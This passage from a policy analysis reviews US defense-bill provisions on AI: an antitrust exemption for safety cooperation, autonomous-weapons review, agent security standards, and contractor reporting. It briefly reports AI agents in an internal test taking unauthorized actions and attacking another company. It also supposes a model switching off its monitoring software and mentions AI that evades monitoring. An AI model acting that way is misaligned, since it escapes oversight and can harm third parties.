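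That bill, set out by Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with a listed AI risk, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such a risk. The list covers

- theft or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
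- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- weak security that exposes a model to those countries or to any of these dangers.

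Loss of control is therefore covered explicitly, which was not true of section 1535, the AGI committee provision.

Suppose three companies find that their next models could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and they agree to hold the models back for 60 days while they build safeguards. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the delay, but would not have to wait for an answer. If a customer later sued them, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement had another purpose. They could lose that defense if an executive's email welcomed the delay as a chance to catch up with a rival.

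The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as still illegal. But the bill's clause preserving those bans covers only sharing information and assistance, not agreements to delay or limit AI. The drafters may have left those agreements out because a joint refusal to release a product can look a lot like a boycott. The bill still would not protect a delay meant to raise prices, because an agreement's only purpose must be safety. But it might protect cloud companies that agreed to stop renting chips to a start-up they thought was careless. The start-up might not find out why, because the notice to the Justice Department would be confidential.

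The protection for companies also grew between June and July. Latta's version required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either could end the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The July 23 bill leaves out the FTC. Once companies have proved their defense, the attorney general can get an injunction only by showing that their cooperation is likely to increase AI security risks overall.

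### Who wanted it?

The exemption had unusually broad support. Its cosponsors included Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Google endorsed it, and safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute did too. The political arm of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had attacked Blackburn's compulsory testing program, also endorsed it.

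The sponsors' case was mostly about China. They stressed distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors had advised the sponsors, explains that one company cannot easily stop this alone because, if several American companies have similar models, a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of them. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

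The article also cites as a precedent the antitrust exemption that Congress passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies had been afraid to share this information. Federal agencies assured them in 2014 that antitrust law should not stand in the way, but uncertainty remained because the agencies could not protect them from private lawsuits. The exemption is a good precedent for sharing information about distillation or dangerous capabilities. It is a weaker one for joint delays, which, unlike warnings about hackers, keep a product from customers.

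### Who objected?

The best-known objections came in September, after the chief executive of Anthropic asked for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A headline in the legal news service Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes a similar view to the administration.

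Cruz and Hawley had disagreed over preemption, but both opposed the antitrust exemption. Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together", according to a Politico report reposted in Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026). Cruz said that companies about to destroy the world should simply stop. Outside Congress, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao opposed the exemption on anti-monopoly grounds, calling the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

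Cruz's answer does not address the problem the exemption was meant to solve. A company that stops alone lets its competitors get ahead, so each may keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Hawley's worry is more serious, because the large companies could do more damage if they also agreed to limit what their smaller rivals could buy. A delay that binds only the companies that agree to it would be a poor way to protect a monopoly, since it would give the others a chance to catch up.

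Some people doubt that companies need an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Existing law probably can for most exchanges of technical information, and official guidance would reassure company lawyers. For joint delays, Congress could protect an agreement for 30 days while the Justice Department reviewed it, and require approval for anything longer. It could also bar companies from using such agreements to cut off outsiders. These changes would address much of Hawley's objection and still allow a quick response in an emergency.

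### What the final negotiation does to outside provisions

Preemption fell under the commerce committees and the antitrust exemption under the judiciary committees, rather than Armed Services. Armed Services leaders have little to gain from a fight over state laws or antitrust, since they can pass the defense bill without either provision. Opponents can therefore keep a provision out without a majority if they have enough votes or influence to make including it look risky.

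Preemption was dropped even though the president and the House majority leader wanted it and their party controlled both chambers. Passing one chamber does not protect a provision either, since a measure on chip exports that the Senate had approved was also dropped from the fiscal 2026 bill. The ban on DeepSeek did survive. It restricted what the Pentagon could use, and few members wanted to defend a Chinese AI company.

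This makes the defense bill a poor route for compulsory testing of private AI models. S. 2938 would face the same difficulty as preemption, with companies and many Republicans opposed to it and the commerce committees claiming jurisdiction over it. The negotiators' caution benefited safety advocates in 2025 by helping to save California's law, but it would probably work against them if they tried to attach a testing bill.

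The antitrust exemption could still return in the fiscal 2027 negotiation. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the House had passed with one that had only cleared the Senate committee, so the final text was not yet settled. To restore the exemption, leaders would need to overcome Cruz's and Hawley's objections or narrow it to information sharing, which has fewer determined opponents.

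## What would the fiscal 2027 defense bills do about military AI?

Rules for the military's use of AI are easier to put in a defense bill than preemption or an antitrust exemption, because they fall within the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction. Both committees included such rules in their bills in June 2026, and the Senate committee went much further. Its bill would put the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and require large AI contractors to report dangerous behavior by their models. Interest in these rules grew partly out of a dispute the previous winter over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model.

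### "Any lawful use"

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). AI companies usually forbid some uses of their models, and Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) adds that the order implied the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

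Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The most serious was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let a foreign adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent reported in October that the dispute was still going on.

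The Pentagon reasonably argued that a commander should not have to check a supplier's terms of service during an operation, and that elected officials are better placed than company executives to decide how the country uses force. But this argument depends on the law setting suitable limits, and few of its limits are specific to AI. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The government can also buy some personal data, such as phone location records, that it might need a warrant to collect itself. Anyone who accepts this argument therefore has a reason to want Congress to write better limits.

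Anthropic's position was also reasonable, since a manufacturer can decline to sell a product for a job it doesn't think the product can do safely. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Punishing the company for refusing is harder to defend, because it discourages other suppliers from admitting what their models do badly.

### The policy already in place

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

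Liang points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve every shot. If a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in one valley during the next hour, choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target may be enough judgment. Some flexibility is sensible, because there is no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun is shooting down incoming missiles. But that flexibility also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

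Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

Until 2026, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The fiscal 2024 act requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires notice of waivers.

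These duties let Congress learn of a policy change but not prevent it. A secretary could delete the requirement for human judgment and still comply with the law by sending Congress a letter. This concern became more pressing on June 5, 2026, when the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum to rewrite the directive.

### From bill to committee text in two days

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the weeks before the Senate committee's markup. They included Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, and Mark Kelly, who worked with Rep. Suhas Subramanyam. The most successful bill came from Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and Chris Coons of Delaware, his counterpart on the defense appropriations subcommittee.

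Coons and Reed introduced their bill on June 8. By the time the committee finished its markup on June 10, the Republican majority had accepted most of the bill's text into the draft defense bill. Two days is too short to negotiate something this detailed, so the two parties had presumably agreed on it beforehand. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, had by then been in the Commerce Committee for more than eight months without a vote.

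Liang reports that the committee also used substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Kelly with a provision that keeps people in charge of lethal force. One likely reason a Republican committee accepted rules for a Republican administration's Pentagon is that the two had been getting along badly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the department.

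### How much human judgment?

The main provision in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1647, begins by making it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI to the extent practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The section therefore sets conditions for using autonomous weapons without trying to discourage their use.

Section 1647 applies to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, for instance by confirming that a building is a valid target. An AI system that only recommends targets to an officer can still cause many deaths if the officer trusts it too much.

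The secretary would have to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. They would have to be able to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop it where its design makes that appropriate, and make sure it complies with the law. They would also need regular practice at identifying threats and targets without AI, and a way to report concerns about a weapon without fear of punishment.

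The bill then divides weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate or high risk. The bill calls these "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they are levels of danger. They determine how thoroughly the Pentagon must test a weapon, not what a person must decide before it fires. The bill would therefore put the directive's key phrase into law without settling what it means.

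### Could someone stop the weapon?

One clause requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended or illegal behavior. This is the closest the section comes to a rule against loss of control. A later, weaker clause requires mechanisms to intervene at every stage of a mission, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

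If an enemy jams radio signals, operators can't reach a drone flying in the area, and the military may have chosen an autonomous drone for that reason. Under the first clause, operators would need some other way to stop the drone. Under the second, the Pentagon could argue that a remote shutdown is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a radio link.

The review rules offer a partial solution. Before development, an official must confirm that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask for new instructions. A timer and a map can enforce these limits without a radio. The limits would not prevent the drone from attacking the wrong target inside the permitted area.

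The weapon must also keep records of how it selected its targets, including its "decision logic", so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. This is straightforward for a system that follows written rules. If the weapon uses a large neural network, the Pentagon can store the network's input images and outputs, but nobody can yet reliably explain from them how the network chose its targets.

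### Who approves it?

The Senate Armed Services Committee describes section 1647 as putting the existing review process into law. That description is mostly true of what reviewers must check, but the bill would change who checks it.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Section 1647 of the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | The Defense Department | Congress |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research, or someone the secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman |
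| Approval before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Same as before development |
| Urgent cases | Deputy secretary can waive the review | No named waiver, but a clause protects rapid deployment in a crisis, conflict or war |

The directive normally requires three senior officials to agree, so any of them can delay a weapon's approval. Under the bill, a weapon would need only one person's approval. The secretary could choose that person and would have a reason to choose someone who agreed with him. The weapon would no longer need approval from the under secretary for policy, who is responsible for considering how a weapon might affect allies or escalate a conflict.

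The Senate clause on urgent cases may be a bigger weakness. It bars reading the section as an obstacle to rapidly deploying AI in "a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The United States was fighting Iran when the committee wrote it, so the Pentagon could have invoked the clause from the first day. The clause doesn't require a decision by a named official, as the deputy secretary's waiver does, or notice to Congress, as section 1061 does.

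An approval would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved too. Three years is reasonable for a missile casing but long for AI software, which a supplier may replace several times in that period. The bill partly addresses this by requiring new tests when a system changes, but the department would decide which changes matter.

Some systems are exempt from the review. These are mostly familiar technology, such as mines, unarmed vehicles, and weapons that defend against sudden or overwhelming attacks by shooting at equipment rather than people. The exemption for autonomous cyber tools that the Pentagon reasonably judges to be nonlethal is more concerning. An AI agent that breaks into foreign networks could spread beyond its target without directly killing anyone, and section 1647 would not require the Pentagon to review it.

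### Testing and near misses

The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that each covered weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Testing would have to cover unexpected behavior and whether the department can quickly retrain a system to correct it. All of the requirements would apply to Level 2 weapons, but only the relevant ones would apply to Level 1 weapons.

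These are good requirements, but the testing office might not be able to carry them out. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A cut that large could force the office to evaluate fewer weapons or evaluate them less thoroughly. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of staff for the office. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would probably have to rely heavily on the military services' own tests.

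The bill also imposes a general duty to take deliberate steps to ensure accuracy, but it sets no maximum error rate. A system that identifies targets correctly 98 percent of the time would make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 strikes, and the Pentagon would decide whether that was acceptable. One limit for every weapon would make little sense, but Congress could require the Pentagon to set a limit for each weapon before testing begins, so that it can't wait for the results and then decide they are good enough.

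A central repository would collect reports of malfunctions, strange behavior and near misses. The department would have to record cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This is one of the best parts of the bill, because serious accidents are rare and near misses can reveal the same flaws without anyone dying.

The committee wants the repository to resemble aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. That system works partly because NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects the reports, and because pilots who report honest mistakes get some protection from penalties. The bill would protect operators who raise concerns, but the department would run the repository itself. Congress would get an annual report on the whole section until 2037, but the bill doesn't guarantee that it would see reports of individual incidents.

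### Nuclear weapons and surveillance

Section 1647 forbids the secretary from using AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three House members, including Ted Lieu, had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban has no exception for crises, but it does not apply where another statute provides otherwise.

Few people want a computer to start a nuclear war, so the ban probably takes away little that the military wants. It also leaves much of the danger unaddressed. An AI system could still warn a president with only minutes to decide that missiles were on their way, estimate its confidence at 95 percent and recommend a response. The president would make the decision, but would rely almost entirely on the system. Gillibrand's bill would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out.

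The surveillance clause is weaker still. It forbids using AI in unconstitutional ways to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, or to analyze information about them. It applies "regardless of the origin of the data", which seems meant to cover data the government buys. But it exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If existing law lets the Pentagon buy a million people's location records and search them with AI, this clause would probably still allow that.

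Pentagon lawyers might be able to avoid the surveillance clause even more simply, by arguing that it doesn't apply to a program that maps the movements of protesters. The section's requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and the bill expressly excludes everything else. The drafters may not have intended to exclude surveillance, and they could fix the problem by stating that the prohibitions cover every use of AI.

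Liang finds the Senate text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Surveillance was one of the two subjects of the Anthropic dispute. The other was fully autonomous weapons, and the bill does not settle that in the company's favor either, since it permits such weapons if they meet its conditions. Its AI sections do not prevent the Pentagon from insisting on "any lawful use" in its contracts.

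Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the steps in Congress but find important gaps in protecting civilians. Section 1653 of the bill would partly fill one of these gaps by making it easier to hold someone responsible. It would require regulations that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. Exercises would have to test whether operators trust AI too readily, and reviews after an attack would have to be able to identify who made the decision.

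Section 1653 requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". If the Pentagon's rewrite weakened the directive, the section's requirement would weaken too. Section 1647 is more durable because its requirements are in the statute itself.

### Agents, pathogens and Chinese models

The Senate bill has about 20 other sections on AI, many of them meant to help the Pentagon use more of it. Section 1641 would create a department-wide system for sharing AI agents, with a registry where users can find approved ones. Section 1642 would require binding security standards for agents by December 15, 2027. The standards would have to cover which actions an agent may take, how the department monitors the agent's behavior, and how to contain an agent that acts without authorization.

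Section 1642 would apply to agents unrelated to weapons, so it could matter more for loss of control than the better-known section 1647. But the department could keep deploying agents throughout 2027 while it wrote the standards, and the Army, Navy and Air Force would have until March 2028 to issue their own guidance. An interim rule requiring every agent to have a log and a working off switch would be easy to write and would fill most of the gap until then.

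Section 1654 would bar the Pentagon from buying or renewing a covered model unless the model had gone through biological safety testing and the secretary had found its safeguards adequate for the risk. This goes further than section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires assessments but lets the department keep using a model that does badly. But the secretary would decide which models are covered and could name none. He could also waive the rule for urgent needs if he told Congress within 30 days. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the rule would probably not take effect until about the end of 2028.

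The bill would also extend the ban on DeepSeek to AI from ten more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The ban would cover models derived from theirs, so an American company could not adjust an Alibaba model and sell it to the Pentagon under a new name. This would be hard to enforce when a supplier hid where its model came from. Section 1652 would help by requiring contractors to provide a detailed list of the models, data and hardware behind each AI product.

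Another program, in section 1655, would build and test highly secure data centers. The Pentagon would have to consult the head of CAISI and plan for AI systems that try to evade monitoring or steal sensitive material on their own. The section sets up research rather than a rule, but few earlier defense provisions treated an AI system as a possible attacker.

### What large AI contractors would have to report

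Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to learn more about the companies that build frontier models (Vincent, October 2026). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions.

The Senate committee's bill already contained a very similar provision, section 1634, in June, so the two senators did not need to offer their bill as a floor amendment to get the idea into the negotiations. Vincent describes their bill as a stand-alone proposal. If the defense bill fails or the negotiators drop section 1634, the senators will have a separate bill ready.

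Section 1634 covers a contractor if its existing or proposed AI contracts total at least $100 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. It also covers a contractor that has spent less if the contractor uses a model from a developer that has spent that much. This prevents a frontier company from avoiding the rules by selling through a smaller firm.

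A covered contractor would have to

- describe its security measures when it bids for a contract, including how it vets employees and who can reach its model weights;
- report known or suspected thefts, sabotage and other serious security incidents;
- report worrying behavior by its models, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized autonomous action, if it could materially affect national security or the Pentagon's work;
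- certify at least once every 90 days that the information it gave with its bid is still accurate;
- notify the secretary within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk.

The secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees. The stand-alone bill also has a seven-day deadline, but Vincent describes it as applying to contractors, who would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying conduct within seven days of finding it material. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as the theft of model weights.

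The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how section 1634 might work. OpenAI probably meets both financial tests. Its agents took unauthorized actions and attacked another company, which could reasonably count as an acute national security risk. If so, OpenAI would have had three days to tell the Pentagon, even though the agents were in an internal test and not doing military work. The secretary would have had another week to tell Congress. S. 2938 would not have required OpenAI to report the incident to anyone.

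Section 1634 also lists "misalignment" among the risks that contractors must report, so a problem with a model's goals can be reportable even if no spy or hacker is involved.

Section 1634 has two main weaknesses. First, it requires contractors to report what they know or suspect, but not to look for problems. A company that tests its models carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't, and may worry that the Pentagon will hold this against it. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every covered contractor to run a minimum set of tests. Second, the section's security advice is voluntary, so a company could accurately describe poor protections every 90 days and never improve them. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from such a company but would not have to.

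The rule also wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon, a limit that Section 889's Huawei ban shared. Anthropic, which the department left out of its May agreements, would be covered only if it had or sought large contracts again. But if another contractor used an Anthropic model, the secretary could make that contractor obtain the information. Vincent presents the Banks-Gillibrand bill as a way to enforce some safety standards before Congress agrees on rules for the whole industry, and it seems well worth having for that purpose.

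### The shorter House version

The House committee's bill, H.R. 8800, covers autonomous weapons much more briefly than the Senate bill. According to Liang, it would direct the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI, taking into account many of the issues in the Senate bill. It is less specific and leaves more decisions to the department.

One argument for this approach is that the technology changes quickly, and the department can revise a directive in months, while Congress usually gets one good opportunity a year to revise a defense law. The Senate bill's drafters seem to have had this worry, since they describe section 1647 as temporary until the technology needs less direct oversight, though they did not give it an expiration date.

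However, the White House had already told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, so an instruction to update it adds little. A secretary could obey the House text and still decide, after considering the question, that not every weapon needs a way for people to stop it. The Senate version is better on this point despite its loopholes, because it gives Congress a standard to hold the department to. The strongest compromise would keep a few firm requirements in law, such as human control over nuclear launch and a means of shutting weapons down, and leave the testing methods to the directive.

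### Where the bills stand

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill late on June 4, after debates on the Iran war and other subjects that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill over the war. *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines except for Majority Leader John Thune, who voted no for procedural reasons. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, complained that Trump had started the war "without authorization".

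The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it may have affected the AI provisions. Senators lost the chance to use floor amendments to strengthen the surveillance clause, close the cyber exemption, or remove section 1647. Removing section 1647 would have been difficult anyway, because both parties' committee leaders had accepted it.

The House narrowly passed H.R. 8800 on July 22 under the rule that attached the SAVE America Act, a voting measure. Few Senate Democrats would vote for a final bill that included the Act, so Republican leaders would probably have to drop the voting measure to reach 60 votes.

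Democrats were still seeking changes to the bill in mid-November, Ioanes reported. The Senate had apparently not passed its own version, so the committee's June text, S. 4784, was presumably the Senate's position in the negotiations. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the matching spending bill, also treats S. 4784 as the year's defense authorization bill and describes the spending bill's 3.6 percent military pay raise as consistent with it. Both chambers' AI provisions were therefore still under consideration.

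If the bill becomes law, it seems likely to include some version of the rules on autonomous weapons, because both chambers want the Pentagon to update its policy and no other committee has a strong claim to the subject. The detailed parts of section 1647 are more likely to be dropped. The negotiators could easily settle on the House's instruction to update the directive and add the nuclear ban, which would please both sides and let the Pentagon decide almost everything else. Section 1634 has a Republican and a Democratic champion and affects only companies that want large Pentagon contracts, so it has a better chance of passing than any bill that would regulate private AI developers generally.

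If Congress does not finish the bill by early January 2027, both versions expire. The new Congress could start again with the same text, but by then the Pentagon might already have rewritten Directive 3000.09.

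## Which AI risks did Congress favor?

The AI provisions in the fiscal 2027 bills could still change in early December 2026, so the fiscal 2026 act is a better guide to what Congress will enact. Of 22 AI provisions in that act, nine mainly promote the use of AI, eight mainly guard against foreign rivals or theft, four mainly govern the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use, and only one is mainly about AGI or loss of control.

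### Counting the provisions

The count starts from GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), a market research service's list for government contractors. The list includes 20 sections of the act, which GovWin says has nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's. It leaves out section 1061, on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy, and section 6604, one of two bans on DeepSeek. Adding them makes 22, which is consistent with the "nearly two dozen" that Basumallik and colleagues counted.

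Each section goes under the purpose most of its instructions serve. Instructions to use, buy or develop AI count as adoption. Defending AI against outsiders, avoiding foreign products and studying Chinese industry count as protection from rivals or theft. Testing, standards and oversight for the government's own AI count as governance. The last category covers planning for systems more capable than today's and for systems that people can't correct or stop.

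| Purpose | Sections | By main purpose | Close cases moved to governance | Every purpose counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | 224, 245, 347, 350, 547, 1007, 1234, 1534, 6602 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Foreign rivals or theft | 1513, 1515, 1532, 6601, 6604, 6616, 6703, 6708 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Governance of military and intelligence AI | 1061, 1512, 1533, 6603 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Loss of control and AGI | 1535 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
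| Total | | 22 | 22 | 32 |

Three sections could reasonably count as governance instead. Section 1513 sets security requirements for AI the Pentagon buys, section 1534 creates sandboxes where people can test AI as well as learn to use it, and section 6602 makes intelligence agencies track how well their AI performs. Counting all three as governance produces a three-way tie.

The last column counts a section once for each purpose it serves. Section 1535, the AGI committee provision, appears in all four rows because it also covers adoption, adversaries' AI and guardrails. The three close cases also count under governance. Section 1533 also counts as adoption. Sections 245 and 1512 also count as protection, section 245 because it requires safeguards for the biological data it collects. Section 1061 counts under loss of control because the weapons policy it monitors is meant to preserve human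 judgment.

The order of the first three purposes therefore depends on judgment calls, but loss of control comes last under any count. The counts also depend on which list is used. Without the three that are mainly about Chinese biotechnology, the eight protection provisions would fall to five. But GovWin omits the act's new limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which Kraus thinks may be the act's most significant step toward separating the two countries' technology industries. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counts 37 AI-related sections, including one on the small-drone industry and one on data skills at embassies.

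Counting provisions also gives small and large ones equal weight. Section 547 starts a Navy training pilot, while section 1513 could change the security of every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. Most of the adoption provisions are modest and have the military try commercial AI in logistics, vehicle maintenance and financial audits. They also cover things the Pentagon already wanted to do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives troops and staff AI from Google and other companies, in the same month the act became law. The four governance provisions may have changed the department's plans more than the nine adoption provisions.

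### DeepSeek and Chinese chips

Section 1532 gave the secretary of defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to remove from Pentagon systems any AI made by DeepSeek or its funder, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. According to CSET, it also covers companies associated with High Flyer and bars contractors from using the banned AI in their work for the department. This restriction on contractors is narrower than section 889, which barred the government from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei equipment at all. Under section 1532, a consulting firm could apparently use DeepSeek to write advertisements for a shoe company if it kept the model out of its Pentagon work.

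Accounts differ on how far the ban extends beyond these companies. The Congressional Research Service describes it as also covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus says the section only tells the secretary to consider guidance against other companies that are based in adversary nations or support the Chinese military. His reading seems more likely, because the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would add ten named Chinese companies to the ban. That would be mostly unnecessary if the Pentagon already had to exclude all Chinese AI.

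The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical functions, as long as the department takes steps to reduce the risk. Some exception of this kind is necessary because the Pentagon would struggle to learn what Chinese models can do without running them.

Section 6604 requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems. Kraus reads it as a ban on the company's app, while section 1532 covers all its models. Using the app sends an analyst's questions to a Chinese company, but DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an analyst could avoid this by running a downloaded model on an agency computer. That model could still have biases or hidden flaws from its training, and on Kraus's reading section 6604 would not keep it out. The testing standards that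 section 6603 requires might catch some of these problems.

Provisions on chip exports have met more resistance. The Senate's fiscal 2026 bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Nvidia and other chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House bill had no such provision, and negotiators left the act out of the final bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks (2026), the act's sponsor, says that a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips adopted the act's core principles. In 2026, Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren pushed to add three more bills to the defense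 bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwells to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three, and Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text had not come out by December 4.

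### Who has to obey?

None of the 22 provisions puts a duty on an AI developer that does not sell to the government. The provisions mostly instruct officials, though Sections 1513 and 1532 also apply to contractors. Bills that had not passed by early December 2026, including S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, would impose broader duties to undergo testing, report incidents or hold back a dangerous model.

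Suppose a developer's new model switches off the software that monitors it. If the Pentagon uses the model widely enough, officials will eventually have to assess it under section 1533. If only the developer's own staff use the model, the fiscal 2026 act doesn't require the company to tell anyone, fix the problem or delay its release. The FRONTIER Act would probably require the company to report the incident as a loss of control, and could let the government restrict the model if the danger were great and imminent.

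Congress does regulate private companies through the defense bill, but it has been more willing to restrict what American companies sell to China or invest in there than what they build at home. The investment limits in the fiscal 2026 act bind private investors. They let the Treasury Department prohibit some American investments in Chinese AI and chips and require notice of others, with penalties for violations. Kraus reports that Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program, about nine times what the Treasury had requested annually in early 2024. The chip bills would also bind Nvidia.

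This distinction makes sense if the main danger is that China gets powerful AI, but much less sense if the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, because an American model could do this without anyone exporting a chip.

### Can government contracts reach developers?

Government purchasing could still affect how companies build AI, because a safeguard the Pentagon demands may also protect a developer's other customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the rules under section 1513 will give suppliers a commercial reason to build in security from the start.

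Toh also points to the model contract terms under section 6602, which are meant to secure the government's rights to technical data and make it easier to combine different suppliers' products. An agency with these rights can more easily drop a supplier whose AI performs badly or turns out to be unsafe. But agencies do not have to use the model terms, and they might not insist on them when only a few companies can build what they want.

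The Pentagon has less financial power over the largest AI developers than over ordinary defense contractors. The full $200 million from one of its 2025 AI contracts would be about 0.7 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year. A contract may also bring prestige and access to classified work, but a company could still give one up if meeting its conditions cost too much.

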